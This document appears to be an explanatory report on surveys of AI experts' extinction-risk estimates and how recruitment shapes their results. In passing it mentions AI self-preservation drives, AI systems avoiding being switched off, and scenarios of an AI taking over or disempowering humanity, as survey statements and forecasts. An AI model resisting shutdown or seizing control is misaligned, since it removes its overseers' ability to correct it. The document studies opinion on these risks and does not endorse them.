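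Expertise in AI can't be the whole explanation either. The nuclear and biological experts weren't AI specialists, yet they put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, about five times the superforecasters' figure. One biology expert later said that on the AI questions they "just went with what everyone else was predicting". Others may have done the same, in which case the 2% partly reflects the AI experts' views.

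The superforecasters differed from the experts in several other ways that could lower their estimates. They were practised in turning vague impressions into probabilities and in asking how often similar things have happened before, a habit that leads to low estimates for an event that has never happened. They were also chosen for their record of accuracy, and the organisers found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. However, predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting events, and the Forecasting Research Institute's later accuracy check found no overall advantage for superforecasters.

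Knowledge of AI may have had the opposite effect. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, thought many of the others saw recent progress as more of the hype that had ended in disappointment before. McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough at the technology to see why this time might be different. Another participant complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. Both may be right, since participants had to divide their attention among dozens of questions.

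The 42% and the 9% can't be used to estimate bias, because the two groups differed in training, knowledge, past accuracy and how unusual it was for them to take part, as well as in their ties to EA. Karger accepts that "who were your experts?" is a very good criticism, and calls the recruitment "somewhat ad hoc". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it would have been better to choose some 2,000 people by a clear rule and sample from them, much as AI Impacts starts from a list of authors. The organizers could then have calculated a response rate and compared their experts with the group they were drawn from, though judging by the ESPAI, most of the 2,000 would have declined.

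## Are experts from safety and effective-altruist networks biased or better informed?

The XPT's published results don't show how much the experts with EA ties differed from the other experts. Surveys of people who work on AI safety come closer to showing this, because their organisers recruited almost entirely through safety and EA networks.

### Surveys of safety researchers

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and some people who had recently left OpenAI. Bensinger also asked representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to forward the survey to colleagues who worked on the subject. Forty-four people answered, a response rate of about 38%.

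Both questions asked for the chance that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Individual answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%. The medians are four and six times the ESPAI's 5%. But "drastically worse than it could have been" includes futures in which everyone survives, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

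Bensinger had expected even more worry, predicting in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk in the first question above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who roughly fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. Bensinger was at the centre of the network and still overestimated how worried its members were, although Bensinger thought the field had also changed since 2017.

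Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran a similar survey in August 2020 and published a summary in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers, some independent and the rest at safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked people to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% among five ways it could have happened and an "other" category. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other". These figures look like the ESPAI's, but they assume a catastrophe, so a person who put the chance of one at one in a million could have given the same answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) called it "a new expert survey", while noting that it was "a little different" from earlier ones.

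Both response rates are far above the ESPAI's 15%. But a high rate only makes respondents more likely to resemble the other people on the list, and everyone on these lists had already chosen to work on the dangers of AI.

### Field's comparison of three groups

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed safety researchers, academics and people in industry on the same statements. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, or about 10%. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge. The fellowship, which funded the survey and where Field was a fellow, supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample.

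Participants rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The mean ratings for some of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
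| Self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

How much the three groups differed depended heavily on the statement. On average, all three agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and they hardly differed on whether advanced AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves. They disagreed most about whether people overstate the risks and whether an off switch would work.

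The overall mean for "overstated" was 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, so the mean for everyone else must have been about 3.29:

(3.13 − 0.093 × 1.57) ÷ 0.907 = 3.29

If safety researchers made up a share s of the sample instead, the overall mean would be:

s × 1.57 + (1 − s) × 3.29

If safety researchers made up 17% of the sample, the average would be 3.0, which is exactly neutral. At 50%, it would be 2.43, which is clear disagreement. Field could therefore have reversed the sample's average verdict just by recruiting about twice the proportion of safety researchers.

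The figure of 1.57 comes from very few people. Field reports 111 respondents, but 9.3% of 111 isn't a whole number. The published shares (66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others) fit 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, so about 25 participants apparently didn't give their occupation. The safety researchers' means for all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of the eight rated them. If so, their ratings for "overstated" add up to 11, which could mean that three people chose 1 and four chose 2, or that six chose 1 and one chose 5.

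There were seven safety researchers, so changing one answer from 1 to 5 would raise their mean by 0.57. Even so, a gap of 1.7 points between them and the academics would be unlikely to arise by chance if the seven were a random sample. But most came from one fellowship, so their mean of 1.57 is a poor estimate of what safety researchers in general think.

### Two explanations for the same gap

Critics can explain the gap by who enters the field:

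1. Researchers who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to take up safety work.
2. Their new colleagues and funders mostly share that view, so few people around them challenge it.
3. Safety researchers would therefore give high estimates even if their work had taught them nothing about the risk.
4. Their high estimates are therefore little evidence that the risk is high.

Defenders can explain it by what people in the field know:

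1. Judging the risk requires arguments and findings that most machine-learning researchers never need to learn.
2. Safety researchers know this material, and most other AI researchers don't.
3. People who know the arguments on a question tend to judge it better.
4. A survey that leaves safety researchers out therefore discards the best-informed opinions.

The first premise of the selection argument is hard to doubt, and the effect needn't be strong. In the 2022 ESPAI, 48% of participants gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with the 58% of Bensinger's 19 researchers who gave more than 10% on the question about safety research. Selection alone would produce that difference if worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely as others to enter the field:

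(58 ÷ 42) ÷ (48 ÷ 52) = 1.5

With the 38% from the 2023 ESPAI, the ratio would have to be 2.2. These figures are rough because the questions were different and 19 people is a tiny sample, but a fairly ordinary preference for working on what worries you could explain the whole gap.

The estimates could still be right, since people can enter a field because of a true belief. Selection shows only that their agreement isn't independent confirmation of that belief. It also affects the comparison groups. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone may not want a job building it, which may partly explain why people in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated.

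Critics also point to funding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers suspect the movement influenced how the ESPAI framed its questions about existential risk. Inviting different respondents wouldn't resolve that complaint, because it is about the people who wrote the questions.

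The knowledge argument has good evidence for its second premise. Field asked participants about "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. 63% of participants, and 70% of the academics, had never heard of this basic idea in AI safety or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that an expert in computer vision isn't necessarily an expert in AI safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

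The third premise is the weak one. Knowing the arguments usually helps when a field can find out which ones are wrong, but nobody has been able to check an estimate of extinction risk. Much of the safety literature was also written by people already worried about AI risk. Researchers who find its starting assumptions implausible have little reason to keep reading, so a test of its vocabulary partly measures agreement with it.

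Both arguments can be partly right. People might enter the field because they are worried and then learn things that justify more worry, or less. The dispute is over how much their estimates depend on what they have learned.

### Do the arguments change people's minds?

If knowledge explains the gap, people who learn the arguments should move towards the safety researchers' view. A comparison between people who do and don't already know the arguments can't test this. In the 2023 ESPAI, for example, people who had thought a lot about the issue gave higher extinction estimates, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

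Field has the same problem. Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Even that correlation could come largely from the safety researchers in the sample. If they scored one and a half standard deviations higher on familiarity than everyone else, their presence alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity made no difference among the other participants.

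Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned what to read. Each read one of four short texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article about preventing AI misuse. The WIRED article served as a baseline because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

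This is only weak evidence against the knowledge argument. Eighty-seven people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, and a safety researcher's opinion may depend on years of work that a short excerpt can't convey.

A longer event changed people's estimates more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers from 89 people who heard Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, speak and take questions at Harvard for about an hour in March 2026. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard "a little" about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised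 them.

The newcomers' response shows that hearing the arguments can increase worry, at least for an evening and among people who chose to attend. It doesn't show that they became better judges of the risk, since a persuasive speaker can raise estimates whether or not the case is sound. The study also had no comparison group, and Soares is one of the paper's two authors. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more worried than people who knew less. Other surveys do find a difference between these groups, but it may have disappeared here because everyone had been interested enough to come.

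There is less evidence from inside the field. In Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey, 69% of respondents said that since their first year in AI safety or governance they had lowered their probability for one well-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI quickly takes over the world. Safety researchers evidently revise the views they arrived with. But respondents were told to assume a catastrophe, so they could have come to see other scenarios as more likely without becoming less worried overall.

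### Eight weeks of argument between worried and sceptical experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more thorough attempt to see whether arguments could close the gap. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants for an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The results also bear on the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion, made that July, that many of the XPT's participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk.

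The sceptics came from the XPT. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers wanted the concerned group to be people likely to put the risk above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely for safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

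The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Members of the two groups debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

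The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The groups' median answers to this and some related questions were:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
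| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times, and argument explains little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the response of governments and the public to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. (A sixth also went up, but only to correct a typing error.)

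These sceptics had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject and could explain the other side's case well, yet they still put the risk at about one in a thousand. This counts against the idea that low estimates come mainly from ignorance of the arguments. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought the groups together.

But the organisers had chosen people who were unlikely to change their views. The sceptics had already kept their low estimates through four months of discussion in the XPT, so the selection had probably excluded anyone the arguments could easily persuade. The concerned participants had mostly made up their minds too. We can't infer from this result how a random sample of ESPAI participants would respond to 80 hours on the same material, and some of them might change their views substantially.

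Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to general assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems.

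This suggests that people could select into AI safety work because of how they reason, even if they weren't already worried about AI. Someone who trusts long chains of reasoning is more likely to find the case for AI risk convincing, and so more likely to take up safety work. They would also learn more from studying that case, by their own standards. Selection and learning would then both result from the same trust in long arguments, and the gap between the two sides would persist however much they read.

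Participants' views also depended on the views of people they trusted. For each group, one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in those peers' reasoning than pressure to conform. Either way, 11 people in the same network provide less evidence than 11 who reached their conclusions independently.

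The groups' long-run estimates were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population because of AI systems acting against human intentions, and a collapse in human well-being. The large gap in the estimates for 2100 is therefore partly about timing, and a survey limited to this century would exaggerate how much the groups disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all.

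### Does the record of past forecasts favour either side?

Comparing past predictions with what happened could show whether the worried experts know more. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the XPT's near-term questions in 2025, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

The experts did better on AI. The institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025:

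| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did, though the outcomes surprised them too. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. The true factor is much smaller, because largely the same advances in language models led to all four.

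An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023 more than the other groups did. Machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

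These results suggest that people who know AI are better at predicting its progress. The published comparisons don't separate experts with ties to the safety community or effective altruism from other AI experts, so they don't show whether experts with those ties predict better.

Benchmark scores are also only indirect evidence about extinction risk. An extinction forecast depends on how capable AI becomes, whether it acquires dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone and whether people would stop it in time. Test scores bear mainly on capability, and the two groups in the adversarial collaboration almost agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100. Faster progress than expected counts against the sceptics' view that AI won't displace humans as the main force in the world until around 2450, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI systems would do with that power.

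The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether participants with more accurate short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-run existential risks. The correlations were all close to zero. This supports neither side, but the test was weak. Only 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and many of those were about topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, so skill at these questions may have little to do with foreseeing an unprecedented event.

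Humanity's survival to 2100 would barely help settle whose forecasts were better. The XPT's superforecasters put the probability of surviving the threat from AI at 99.62%, and its AI experts put it at 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.03. The final medians in the adversarial collaboration were further apart, but getting through the century without an existential catastrophe from AI would still favour the lower risk estimate by a factor of only 1.25, leaving most of the disagreement unresolved.

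## Does the way experts are recruited change which AI risks come out on top?

Governments and funders often need to know which AI risk to tackle first, as well as how likely the worst one is. Critics suspect the ESPAI of attracting people who worry about extinction, so one might expect its participants to rank an AI catastrophe above other dangers. They ranked false information first instead. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five had the largest shares answering "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

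- AI making it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
- AI systems manipulating public opinion on a large scale: 79%
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73%
- AI systems worsening economic inequality: 71%

Grace and colleagues' chart orders scenarios from the most to the least extreme concern. The scenario closest to the debate about extinction, a powerful AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe, comes seventh, just below biased AI systems making injustice worse.

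Correcting the bias that critics suspect would probably push catastrophe further down. False information's place at the top is also fairly secure. Its true share would be as low as 71%, the figure for inequality, only if people highly concerned about false information were about 2.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else. The order of the bottom three risks is much less certain, because they are within two points of each other and each has a sampling error of about two points.

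### What "concern" measures

Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their results can't separate these reasons. Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that deepfakes will do moderate harm and gives a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone. The second is far worse in expected deaths, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million. But few people calculate expected deaths when they fill in a questionnaire, and someone who pays more attention to likelihood would rate deepfakes higher. The scale also stops at "extreme", so someone who gives both scenarios that rating can't show that one seems a thousand times worse.

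The thirty-year limit also matters because it ended in 2053, only six years after the date by which participants collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. A participant who feared what such machines would do in the long run could reasonably have given that danger a lower rating for the next three decades. The question about extremely bad outcomes had no such limit, and 58% of participants gave those outcomes at least a 5% chance. A participant could consistently give that answer and be more concerned about false information before 2053.

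Questions about extinction also probably didn't influence the ranking, because the participants who rated everyday risks did so before extinction came up in the survey, according to AI Impacts.

### Two wider searches for AI experts

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited a much larger group for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers. In the summer of 2024, they emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, as well as people who develop it.

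Grace puts this survey's response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, because they count different groups. Of the people emailed, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. The fairest comparison with the 2023 ESPAI is the share of people who finished. For the ESPAI, that was about 13% of all the addresses found, including those that bounced, or roughly 2.5 times the London survey's rate.

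Grace also objected that the London team had chosen its population in a way outsiders couldn't check and had excluded 20% of the completed surveys. Those objections concerned an earlier version, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The 2026 paper names the categories and dates used to build the list, and explains that the team analysed only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with nonrespondents for the ESPAI. The 2026 paper still doesn't do this, though it acknowledges that some self-selection is likely.

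Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, looked beyond research papers. It listed authors and speakers from 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024, kept those living in the United States, and received 1,013 completed surveys. The list covered NeurIPS and AAAI, business summits, meetings on AI in finance and government, and two conferences on ethics, FAccT and AIES. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had complained to Scientific American that the ESPAI left out exactly those two. (Mitchell did get an ESPAI invitation, but ignored it as an email from strangers asking for more work.)

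Pew and the ESPAI had almost the same response rates, 12% and 12.7%, when both counts include people whose email addresses couldn't be found. The ESPAI's 15% figure leaves those people out.

AI Impacts kept the topic vague in its invitations, but Pew rewrote its emails to be more appealing and to stress why the topic mattered, because the first ones had brought in very few responses. Pew also tested a $25 gift card on 400 people and then offered one to everybody. Stressing the topic may have drawn in more people with strong positive or negative views on AI.

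A broad list doesn't guarantee a balanced sample. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the survey, Brian Kennedy says the team tried to reach groups that are scarce in computing, for example by including NeurIPS meetings for Black and Latino researchers. Pew still heard from too few Black or Hispanic experts to report their answers separately. NeurIPS and AAAI also publish far more papers than FAccT or AIES, so technical researchers probably dominated the list. Pew didn't weight the results because nobody knows the makeup of the field, and it says the results represent only the people who answered.

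### Do the rankings agree?

Two smaller surveys recruited people who work on AI risks. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 experts which areas of research on AI reliability and security deserved priority. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through a conference for both fields.

| Survey | Recruitment channel | Response rate | What people rated | What came top |
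|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | Emails to authors at six AI venues, $50 | 15% | Eleven scenarios, by concern deserved over thirty years | False information (86%), manipulation of opinion (79%) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, list | Emails to authors of AI papers on arXiv, unpaid | 4.3% to 7.6% | Negative effects on people's lives, from a list written for the British public | Misinformation (77%), use of data without consent (65%) |
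| O'Donovan and colleagues, open question | As above | As above | The one thing that worried them most, in their own words | Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) |
| Pew Research Center | Emails to authors and speakers at 21 conferences, $25 | 12% | Seven concerns | Inaccurate information (70%), impersonation (about two-thirds) |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Emails to authors cited in the survey's own list of topics, and other specialists | 10.3% | 105 research areas, by importance and tractability | Forecasting new capabilities, testing for help with weapons of mass destruction |
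| Bo and colleagues | Conference attendees, social media, targeted searches, unpaid | Unknown | Four scenarios, by risk and imminence | Biased decisions and human extinction, both rated high-risk |

The percentages for the London team's list come from Tech Brew (2025), and those for Pew's seven concerns come from *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

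False or inaccurate information came first in all three surveys that gave a broad group of AI experts a list of harms. The organisers recruited from different lists of names, and one paid participants $50, another $25 and the third nothing. Two of the teams criticise each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the ESPAI, and that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Since both teams found that false information came first, the sympathies of either team are unlikely to explain that result.

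However, the three results aren't independent, because a researcher who published at NeurIPS every year and posted the papers on arXiv could have received all three invitations. The surveys took place between October 2023 and October 2024, when deepfakes were often in the news, so we can't infer from them how researchers would rank the risks now.

The choice of options may explain some of the agreement. Pew's list of concerns didn't include a catastrophe, so catastrophe could not have come top however Pew had recruited its experts. In a separate question, 20% of Pew's experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause "major harm to humans" within twenty years, and 46% thought it unlikely. We can't tell where they would have ranked that harm against inaccurate information or impersonation.

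The two smaller surveys had different top results, but this is poor evidence that people closer to the risks rank them differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked about research areas, which are possible remedies rather than harms. Bo and colleagues offered only four scenarios, chosen to differ in how serious and how close they were.

### How the same people can produce two rankings

The London survey shows how much question format alone can change a ranking. Misinformation ranked first when participants chose from a list, with 77% selecting it. When they were asked to write in their own words the one thing that worried them most, only 8.8% mentioned misinformation, and it ranked third behind malicious use and misuse. Recruitment was the same for both questions, although about an eighth of participants left the open one blank.

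The same open question produced the survey's best-known result, that only about 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term dangers. The result counts against the idea that extinction is the main worry of most AI researchers, but it doesn't conflict with the ESPAI, where 38% of participants gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The share for misinformation was 77% on one question in the survey and 8.8% on another, so a low share for existential risk in the open question is compatible with widespread concern about it.

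The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Researchers read 3,718 answers and assigned each up to three of 51 categories. "Existential risk" came sixteenth, with 3.4%. Worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control went into a separate category, "alignment and control", which got 4.0%. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this involved subjective judgment and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

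Merging those two categories would give up to 7.4%, depending on how many answers belonged to both. That could put the combined category fourth, just ahead of jobs at 7.1%. Adding "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" would raise the maximum to 12%, above malicious use. But someone could just as well merge malicious use with misuse, which would give up to 20.5% and put malicious use back in first place. Fear of AI getting out of control could therefore rank anywhere from first to sixteenth, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers.

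### Comparing groups that answered the same questions

Comparisons within one survey are better evidence about recruitment, because the options, wording and date are the same for everyone. In the London survey, where women made up 18% of the sample, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry. If half the sample had been women, the overall figure for bias would have been about 6%. Assuming the shares for other risks stayed the same, bias would have risen from eighth place to fifth, and the top four would not have changed.

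Beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI) made more difference. About half of the participants agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 5% of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. If a survey recruited only people who doubt that AGI is inevitable, hype could easily come near the top of its list and existential risk near the bottom.

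Extinction probably wouldn't come first in a survey that recruited only people who think AGI is inevitable, since the 5% of them who named it is less than half the share of all respondents who named malicious use. But safety researchers are a much narrower group, and in Field's survey they differed sharply from academics on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. The London team didn't report safety researchers' answers separately, so we can't tell from its results which risk they would put first.

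Where people worked had a smaller effect. Participants in companies were somewhat more likely than those in universities to name hype (7% versus 4%) and jobs (9% versus 7%). Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in both groups.

Pew gave its list of concerns to 5,410 American adults as well as to the experts. The shares who were extremely or very concerned were:

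| Concern | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |
| Loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

Experts and the public were close on inaccurate information and bias, but far apart on job loss. Job loss came last of the seven concerns among experts, 30 points behind bias, but was about level with bias among the public. A survey that counted ordinary workers as experts on how AI affects work would produce a quite different ranking of the same concerns.

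Female experts were much more worried than male experts about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, but about equally worried about impersonation and job loss. Loss of human connection worried 45% of the women and 35% of the men. If half the sample had been women, the overall figure for that concern would have been 40% instead of 37%, still well below the figure for bias and well above the one for job loss.

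Changing the mix of experts can move a mid-ranked risk up or down several places. Asking the public instead of experts also changes which risks rank highest, since more of the public was highly concerned about impersonation than about inaccurate information. The expert groups compared here all came from broad searches, and experts recruited through separate networks may differ more.

### When the experts and the options come from the same papers

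The research-priorities survey recruited its experts partly through the list of research areas it asked them about. O'Brien and colleagues compiled 105 areas, starting from a recent review of language model safety, and cited key publications for each. They invited each publication's first author and some of the co-authors, as well as specialists they found through further reading or whom other experts recommended. Researchers whose topics were missing from the list were therefore less likely to be invited.

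The team invited 515 people and 53 responded, a rate of 10.3%, though the report gives 10.6%. Some of the 53 may not have been invited, because the survey was anonymous and people could forward it. O'Brien and colleagues mention forwarding and "network bias" as possible reasons why some topics attracted many more answers than others. If people did forward the survey, the true response rate was lower, and part of the sample came through unrecorded personal contacts.

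Participants rated only the areas they knew. They rated each one from 1 to 5 on how much solving its problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and on how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a score out of 25. Areas received about five ratings on average, and 29 had too few to rank.

Research on forecasting what AI systems will be able to do as they grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Its importance rating, the maximum 5.0, was the average of three people's answers. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the average would have been 4.33 and the score 18.4, and the area would have ranked sixth.

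Another problem, besides the small numbers, is that different people rated different areas, so a high score may mean that an area is important or that the people who work on it are enthusiastic about it. A larger sample recruited in the same way wouldn't fix this, because each area would still be rated by its own specialists. The survey was also anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether participants favoured their own work.

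The definition of severe harm also favoured some topics. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and left out research on policy and on AI's wider effects on society. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Safety researchers may well consider such tests the best use of money, but someone mainly concerned about discrimination or the loss of human connection would have found few of their priorities on the list.

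### Recruiting at a conference for both safety and ethics

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics often attend separate conferences, so a survey that recruits at only one kind will mostly reach one group. Bo and colleagues chose the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI because it attracts both. They wrote to attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior position. They also recruited through social media posts and searched Google Scholar for authors in fields with too few participants. Because the social media posts were open, they couldn't calculate a response rate for the whole sample.

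The 93 participants were 32 technical researchers, 26 people who studied AI's interaction with society, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy or similar fields. All rated the same scenarios for imminence and for risk, which Bo and colleagues defined as likelihood multiplied by severity. Participants therefore had to combine likelihood and severity, which ratings of "concern" leave mixed together. They rated biased decisions and human extinction as the higher risks, but saw biased decisions as much more imminent.

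The three larger groups did not differ significantly in their risk ratings, but governance researchers thought the scenarios were more imminent than the other two groups did. If this pattern held more widely, recruiting from a different discipline would change how urgent the risks looked more than how serious.

With groups this small, however, the survey had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The scenarios also made agreement likely, because Bo and colleagues chose them to be clearly high or low in risk and clearly near or distant, and the ratings mostly matched those categories. Scenarios of similar seriousness would have been a harder test of whether the disciplines rank risks in the same order.

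The sample has its own biases towards North America and Europe, which supplied 91% of participants, and towards universities, where 71% worked. The survey was mainly about research with human subjects, so it may have attracted people who already valued such research. One governance researcher felt that the conference still leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

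People who go to a conference for both safety and ethics researchers have also chosen to spend several days with the other group. Of the 93 participants, 77 identified with more than one area of research. The participants' agreement about risk may not extend to safety researchers who never read the ethics literature, or to ethics researchers who consider talk of extinction a distraction and would not have gone.

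## What would better recruitment look like, and has anyone done it?

AI Impacts paid about $139,000 to the 2,778 people who answered its 2023 survey. For similar money, it could have invited far fewer researchers and tried much harder to reach each one, as lilly proposed on the EA Forum. For example, it could have picked 4,000 people at random from its list and offered them $100 each. If 40% had answered, it would have paid 1,600 people a total of $160,000.

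| | 2023 ESPAI | Smaller sample |
|---|---|---|
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 4,000 |
| Payment per answer | $50 | $100 |
| Response rate | 15% | 40% (assumed) |
| Answers | 2,778 | 1,600 |
| Total payments | $139,000 | $160,000 |
| Sampling error for a share of 58% | ±1.8 points | ±2.4 points |
| Range with no assumptions about nonrespondents | 85 points | 60 points |

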